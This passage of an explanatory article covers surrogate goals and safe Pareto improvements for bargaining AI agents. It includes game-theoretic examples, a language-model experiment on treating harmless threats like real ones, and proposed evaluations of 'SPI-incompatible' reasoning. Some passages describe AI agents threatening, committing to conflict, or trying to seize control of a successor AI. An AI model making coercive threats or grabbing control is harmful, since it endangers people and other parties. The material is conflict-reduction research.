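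His remedy is to make the surrogate threat more attractive. If Bob's agent took a threat to burn $250 as seriously as a threat to press the button, Alice would switch to the surrogate threat. But so would threateners for whom pressing the button really does cost $500, and their threat would then cost half as much to carry out. They could profit if the agent gave in more than 20% of the time, rather than more than a third. Bob has to weigh the chance of diverting more threats against the risk of inviting more.

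In *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), Baumann models a threatener who alone knows how much carrying out each threat would harm her, for example by damaging her reputation. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019) instead models agents who are unsure of their estimates but both know how uncertain those estimates are.

The other problem in Baumann's 2018 post is that two of his requirements conflict. People usually infer what an agent values from what it does, as when an agent that often acts to avoid death seems to want to live. But an agent with a well-designed surrogate goal almost never acts on it, so observers have little reason to believe the goal is real. The agent could prove its sincerity by spending some resources on the goal, but this would be wasteful. Baumann hopes that developers can instead build AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect. Surrogate goals therefore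 suit AI systems that can read one another's code much better than they suit people.

### Kovařík's caravan

In 2021, Vojta Kovařík, an AI researcher with funding from CLR, raised a more basic objection. The argument for surrogate goals assumes that agents behave just as they would without them. But an agent has less reason to give in to a threat if it knows that carrying out the threat will do no harm.

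His example is a caravan that bandits may rob. If they leave it alone, it makes $9. If they demand goods at gunpoint, each side gets $3 when the caravan gives in and loses $2 when it resists. Suppose the caravan promises to treat unarmed bandits exactly as it would armed ones. If unarmed bandits demand goods, each side gets $4 when the caravan gives in. When it resists, the caravan keeps its $9 and the bandits lose $1.

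If the merchant who sends the caravan expects the bandits to come unarmed, his best choice is to tell the caravan to resist. The caravan still keeps its promise, because it would resist armed bandits too, but the bandits are worse off than if they had brought guns and the caravan had given in. With these payoffs, resisting is the better instruction whenever more than half of the bandits come unarmed. Bandits who foresee this will keep their guns, and if the merchant has already told the caravan to resist, people will be shot.

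Oesterheld replied that he did not think this requirement so unrealistic. If an agent adopts a surrogate goal immediately, the new goal guides all its later decisions. Two people in a dispute could also hire lawyers and pay them as if the harmless outcomes were real losses. Each lawyer would then have a reason to bargain as in a real conflict, even if the client begged them to bargain harder. Oesterheld admitted that a client might choose a more aggressive lawyer in the first place.

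This is why the order of commitments matters. Center on Long-Term Risk researchers explain in their 2026 agenda that an agent that already has the surrogate goal has a stake in the threats it faces, so it has no reason to become reckless. Someone without that stake who decides how the agent will bargain may make it too aggressive.

Another commenter suggested that the caravan choose its chance of resisting as if only armed robbery were possible, and keep to that choice when unarmed bandits arrive. Bandits should put down their guns only for a caravan that has made this stronger promise. Kovařík agreed that this would answer his objection, but he did not know how anyone could make such a promise. A world without unarmed robbery might be so different that nobody could say what the caravan would have done there. He thought very powerful AI systems might be able to make the promise. His objection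 therefore seems strongest where many people keep replacing or adjusting their AI agents, since competition would favour the agents that resisted more.

Kovařík also considered an agent that feared water guns as much as real guns and wasted effort campaigning to ban them. He proposed that it fear only the water guns of people who had agreed to use them in place of real ones. Agents who meet repeatedly may still reject a harmless substitute in the hope of a better offer later, and he saw no easy answer to that problem.

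He also wondered why people do not already use surrogate goals if they work. They may do so without noticing, as when two people shout at each other instead of fighting. Baumann tentatively suggests that anger at the burning of a flag might protect a country in a similar way. The commenter thought that humans rarely use the method deliberately because they find it hard to make credible commitments. If a single caravan broke its promise, all the bandits could go back to using guns.

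### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether developers could give a language model a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and checked them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as it would have spent on spreading the rumours. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

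The paper appeared in April 2026 but tested November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with Claude 3 Opus from 2024. The researchers also had to adjust the prompts before testing. Some models never gave in to threats, which would have made equal treatment trivial, while others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The final prompts told models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to harmless ones, so the results are weak evidence of how these models would respond to threats without such instructions.

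The team compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** The model receives an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to treat burning money like a normal threat.
- **Fine-tuning:** Further training teaches GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer default ones.
- **Three steps:** The model first checks whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a separate prompt has the model rewrite it as a default threat, and a third prompt has it respond without seeing the original.
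- **Three steps with trained translation:** This is the same procedure, but with a version of GPT-3.5 specially trained to do the rewriting.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the default threat. They averaged the squared differences and corrected for chance. The correction matters because, with only 20 samples each, two models that both give in exactly half the time would typically appear to differ by about 16 percentage points. On the corrected scale, an error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about three points.

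They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. If the surrogate goal works as intended, a model should act in these scenarios as it did before it had the goal.

| Method | Match between surrogate and default threats | Change in behaviour without a threat | Effect on benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
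| Prompting, no written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | More than 10 points | Large drops for some models |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | Slightly more than 5 points | Large drops for some models |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points | Little or none |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model | Little or none |

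Training the translation step separately also gave better results than simple prompting. Fine-tuning and the three-step method barely changed responses to default threats, and neither made models noticeably more likely to give in to pointless ones. Simple prompting did poorly on default threats and inconsistently on pointless ones. It also lowered Claude 3 Opus's benchmark scores, but not GPT-4's, apparently because Claude refused more questions. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

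Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it has the fewest side effects. If the first two steps work perfectly, it also ensures that the model treats both threats alike, because the model receives the same kind of text either way. A model that could detect that a threat was harmless might refuse.

But the experiment had no threatener, so it showed only that a target can treat two threats almost equally. It did not test whether a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless threat. The models could only give in or refuse, and each surrogate threat had an obvious counterpart. In a real dispute, Bob might answer hostile adverts with adverts of his own, and it is unclear what response to burning money would match that. A default threat might also draw in a third party who would ignore the surrogate.

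The experiment also didn't test acausal threats. Without contact, Bob could not announce his surrogate goal, so Alice would have to predict that he had one and what it was. Baumann thinks agents who can't communicate might need an obvious common choice of surrogate, but an obvious choice is hard to find because almost any harmless object would work.

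## Safe Pareto improvements: limiting the damage when bargaining fails

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI). In general, agents using an SPI arrange beforehand to make any failure to reach a deal less harmful, and otherwise bargain exactly as they would have.

### The Demand Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each government leaves the decision to a commission whose judgment it trusts more than its own. Each commission chooses whether to send the army or only the country's leader, and whether to demand the desert. In this table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

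| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: army, demand | Bobbesia: army, refrain | Bobbesia: leader, demand | Bobbesia: leader, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Leader, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Leader, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is the better choice whatever the other country does, because a country with an army can invade one without. Both commissions will therefore raise armies, which leaves only the four outcomes in the top left. If both demand the desert, they fight a war and each country loses 3.

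The governments can instead tell their commissions to send only leaders and to treat a clash between the leaders' demands as if it were worth −3 to each side, which they could enforce by paying the commissions accordingly. The commissions face the same four pairs of payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Where they would have gone to war, the leaders make conflicting demands and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, both countries get what they would have got anyway.

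The governments can agree to the SPI without forecasting what their commissions will do. Suppose each government is confident that the other side will back down, and so expects a payoff of 2. Neither would agree to settle for 1, but both can accept the SPI, because whichever government turns out to be right still gets its 2. If each commission would demand the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the SPI raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

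Each government must make its instructions conditional on the other's, since a country that sends an army when the other sends only a leader gets 5. It can tell its commission to play the new game if the other government has given the same instruction, and otherwise to send the army and demand the desert. Neither government then gains by changing its instruction alone.

### What the delegates must be like

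The argument requires two assumptions about "outcome correspondence", meaning how the result of one game relates to the result of another. The first is that delegates never choose a strictly dominated action (one that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do), and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. The second is that delegates play two games in corresponding ways if neither has strictly dominated actions and they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs.

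Oesterheld and Conitzer call these assumptions fairly weak but acknowledge that the assumption about dominated actions becomes implausible if delegates can make binding commitments of their own or play repeatedly. This is a serious restriction because commitment races arise among agents who can make such commitments. The assumption about corresponding play ignores that people often settle on an option because its name or context makes it stand out. Two commissions might handle a quarrel between leaders differently from a quarrel between armies, even if their pay were the same in both cases.

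The safety requirement also rules out some good deals. Suppose one of two players will get 4 and the other nothing, with each equally likely to get the 4. Both would do better on average by taking a guaranteed 3 each, but that deal is not an SPI, because the player who would have received 4 would be worse off.

### Doing without delegates

Each country in the Demand Game must be able to see that the other's commission really treats a harmless clash as a war. This takes a lot of insight into how the other side makes decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for SPIs that rely only on promises anyone can check afterwards.

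In their example, two countries dispute a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each will claim it either by announcement or with its navy. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send navies, they fight a war that gives each −10. Before acting, the countries promise what they will do after each result of a "token game", in which each writes its choice on paper and they reveal the papers together. If both wrote "navy", they toss a coin to decide between fighting and making two announcements, which gives each −4 on average instead of −10. Other lotteries give each country 3.2 instead of 2 if both wrote "announcement", and give 5 and 2 instead of 5 and 0 if only one wrote "navy". Every payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so the token game has the same structure as the original and the countries should play it the same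 way.

War remains possible because the countries play the token game themselves, and if its worst result no longer hurt them, they would write "navy" more often.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, get around this with payments. In their version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9, and every other outcome gives the two drivers a combined 6. The drivers sell an investor a contract that pays 24 if both choose to dare in the token game. If both do, they take an outcome worth 6 instead of crashing and pay the investor 24, which leaves each with −9, the same as a crash. An investor who expects each driver to dare one time in six would pay up to two thirds of a point for the contract, and the drivers keep this money whatever happens. The scheme assumes that the drivers can always pay and that payments lose no value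 in transfer, which may not hold for AI systems that value very different things.

Deciding whether a game has an SPI of the delegate kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the idea to someone who chooses which game others will play, such as a market designer. Working out whether one game is a safe improvement on another is still hard in general if the assumptions about how their outcomes correspond can be arbitrary. Under natural assumptions like the two above, a few simple rules of inference are enough to do it efficiently.

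### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define SPIs without mentioning delegates. Let *p* be a list of all the players' strategies, and *u*ᵢ(*p*) what player *i* gets when they follow them. A transformation *f* of those strategies is an SPI if

*u*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*p*) for every player *i* and every *p*,

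and at least one player does strictly better for at least one *p*. They study program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. Unlike the two governments, these players do have beliefs about each other, and they maximise their expected payoffs.

In the Scheduling Game, Alice and Bob each have an AI assistant, and they meet only if the assistants choose the same time slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, Slot 2 is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they don't meet, both get nothing. Suppose each thinks the other has probably submitted a program that chooses its owner's favourite slot but switches when the opposing program never would. Each then does best by submitting a program that always chooses their own favourite slot, and because both do this, they don't meet.

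A renegotiation program wraps a player's original program, its "default", in a few extra steps:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It compares the improvements that the two programs propose on that outcome.
4. If the proposals match, it carries out its part of the improvement. Otherwise, it does what its default would have done.

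If both programs propose Slot 3 whenever their defaults choose different slots, Alice and Bob get 1 each instead of nothing. Adding these steps can't hurt a player who is certain that the others won't punish renegotiation, because everyone acts as before if their proposals don't match.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives another example in its 2026 agenda. Two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but when those demands clash, both agents try to seize control without using the device. The SPI prevents the use of the device but not the conflict itself.

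### The Pareto meet minimum

Renegotiation fails if Alice proposes Slot 1 as the improvement and Bob proposes Slot 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks a shared outcome such that no other shared outcome is better for everyone.

They can guarantee the Pareto meet minimum this way, which gives each player the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. Slots 1 and 2 are efficient. Alice's lower payoff is 1, in Slot 2, and Bob's is 1, in Slot 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1).

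To secure it, Alice adds to her set every outcome that gives Bob exactly 1 and her at least 1. With lotteries between slots, these range from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Bob adds the outcomes from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The two ranges overlap only at (1, 1), so if the players agree on nothing better, they meet in Slot 3. Alice has offered Bob no more than he would have got by giving in to her completely.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players weakly prefer programs with this addition. Suppose each player's program is the best one given that player's beliefs, but some player still gets less than the Pareto meet minimum. Each player can then extend their set without lowering their own expected payoff, and if they all do, everyone gets at least the minimum. The proof that players will extend their sets also assumes that an indifferent player chooses the larger set.

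The theorem requires each player to be certain that others who don't use such programs will treat the player's program just as they would have treated its default. Each player must also be certain that others who do use them will respond to the extra outcomes, if at all, only by adding some of the same outcomes to their own sets. Finally, the players must know one another's payoffs, submit their programs independently and be able to read the submitted code exactly.

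The guarantee is most useful where conflict is much worse than surrender. In Baumann's example of the $500 button, if Alice can demand only $1,000, the efficient outcomes are that she makes no threat, that she backs down, or that Bob pays. Bob's minimum is then $9,000, whereas he would have nothing if she pressed the button. But if she could demand all $10,000, one efficient outcome would leave Bob with nothing, so the guarantee would be worthless to him. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may fail to improve on the minimum even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

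### Would agents adopt an SPI?

Even when an SPI would benefit everyone, agents may disagree about which one to use. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia had another way to send their leaders, in which conflicting demands led to Aliceland peacefully annexing the desert. Aliceland would prefer an SPI based on this option, and Bobbesia would prefer the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this problem but point out that a country can accept whatever SPI the other side demands, provided no further safe improvement on it is possible. In bargaining games like this one, any such SPI prevents the war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Payments made SPIs available much more often, but also tended to make players' preferences among SPIs conflict more.

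Kovařík's objection to surrogate goals applies to other SPIs too, since agents who expect conflict to do little damage have a reason to demand more. Others will then refuse to take part unless they have some assurance that this won't happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

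For example, an agent might demand 60% of a pie whether or not the other side takes part, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known the other side would stay out. Such an agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Kovařík's merchant is another example, because he expects unarmed bandits and therefore tells his caravan to resist all bandits, armed or not.

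Participation independence ensures that the other side's bargaining position is no worse if it accepts the SPI than if it refuses. The case for also requiring foreknowledge independence is less settled, but it seems strong while few agents use SPIs. An agent that demands 60% because it expects an SPI to make conflict less harmful will get into real conflicts more often with agents that have never heard of SPIs.

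The guarantee of the Pareto meet minimum has a related flaw, which Lukas Finnveden pointed out to DiGiovanni. The extended programs offer the fallback to anyone who uses the same kind of program, however hard that player bargains. Suppose Bob would have accepted Slot 1 rather than have no meeting. If Alice's program offers him the fallback, Slot 3, regardless, he gets 1 either way and has no reason to accept Slot 1, so Alice may get 1 instead of 3. The theorem excludes this by assuming that Alice is certain Bob won't respond to the offer by refusing Slot 1, but that certainty is hard to justify when refusing costs him nothing. The likely fix is to offer the fallback only to players who don't bargain harder because of it. DiGiovanni thinks this is straightforward but hasn't confirmed it formally.

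A repaired program might still meet an agent that does not take part in safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) and demands more from everyone who uses them, without checking what each would have done otherwise.

Oesterheld also sees what he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. Sending only leaders is better for both governments than letting their commissions play the original game, but this doesn't show that a government should choose it over a third option, such as ordering its commission to send the army to demand the desert whatever happens. One way to close the gap is to find a transformation that improves on every possible program, including those that demand unconditionally, as DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do. Another is to settle on the SPI before considering any other commitments.

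### How early commitments could rule SPIs out

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early AIs or their developers could make this impossible by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. An exception for when no human can be reached would let the AI adopt one anyway, at little risk.

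Early choices could also remove other agents' reasons to take part. For example, once an AI has fixed its demands, it may be too late to adopt a surrogate goal that others would respond to. Delay protects against rash commitments, but the organisation acknowledges that training models to be cautious could also delay commitments that would support SPIs.

It plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether they make clear mistakes in reasoning about SPIs. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) proposes how to run such tests and what to count as an unambiguous failure. The organisation also wants to persuade AI companies to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort, and to prepare for AI systems to take over some of the research. Its researchers' informal impression so far is that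 models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material.

### SPIs without contact

Two agents without contact can't exchange code, so each would also have to infer what the other would have done if it had not accepted the SPI. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave to future work the cases where players can't read each other exactly. Token games are even harder to apply here, because the players must see each other's choices and share a source of randomness.

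Other parts of the theory fit the acausal setting better. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts resolving to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment, so an updateless agent's policy could replace a submitted program. Because the Pareto meet minimum depends only on the payoffs, two agents who knew enough about each other's values and options could both calculate it without communicating.

If neither agent recognises that the other would accept an SPI, they do what they would have done anyway. A one-sided mistake is more dangerous. Suppose Aliceland wrongly concludes that Bobbesia has accepted the SPI, and sends only its leader to face an army. It gets −5, which is worse than the −3 from a war. If both commissions would otherwise have played the symmetric equilibrium, Aliceland gains 0.25 on average from the SPI when it is right about Bobbesia and loses 5.75 when it is wrong. It should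 therefore take part only if it is more than about 96% sure that Bobbesia has accepted.
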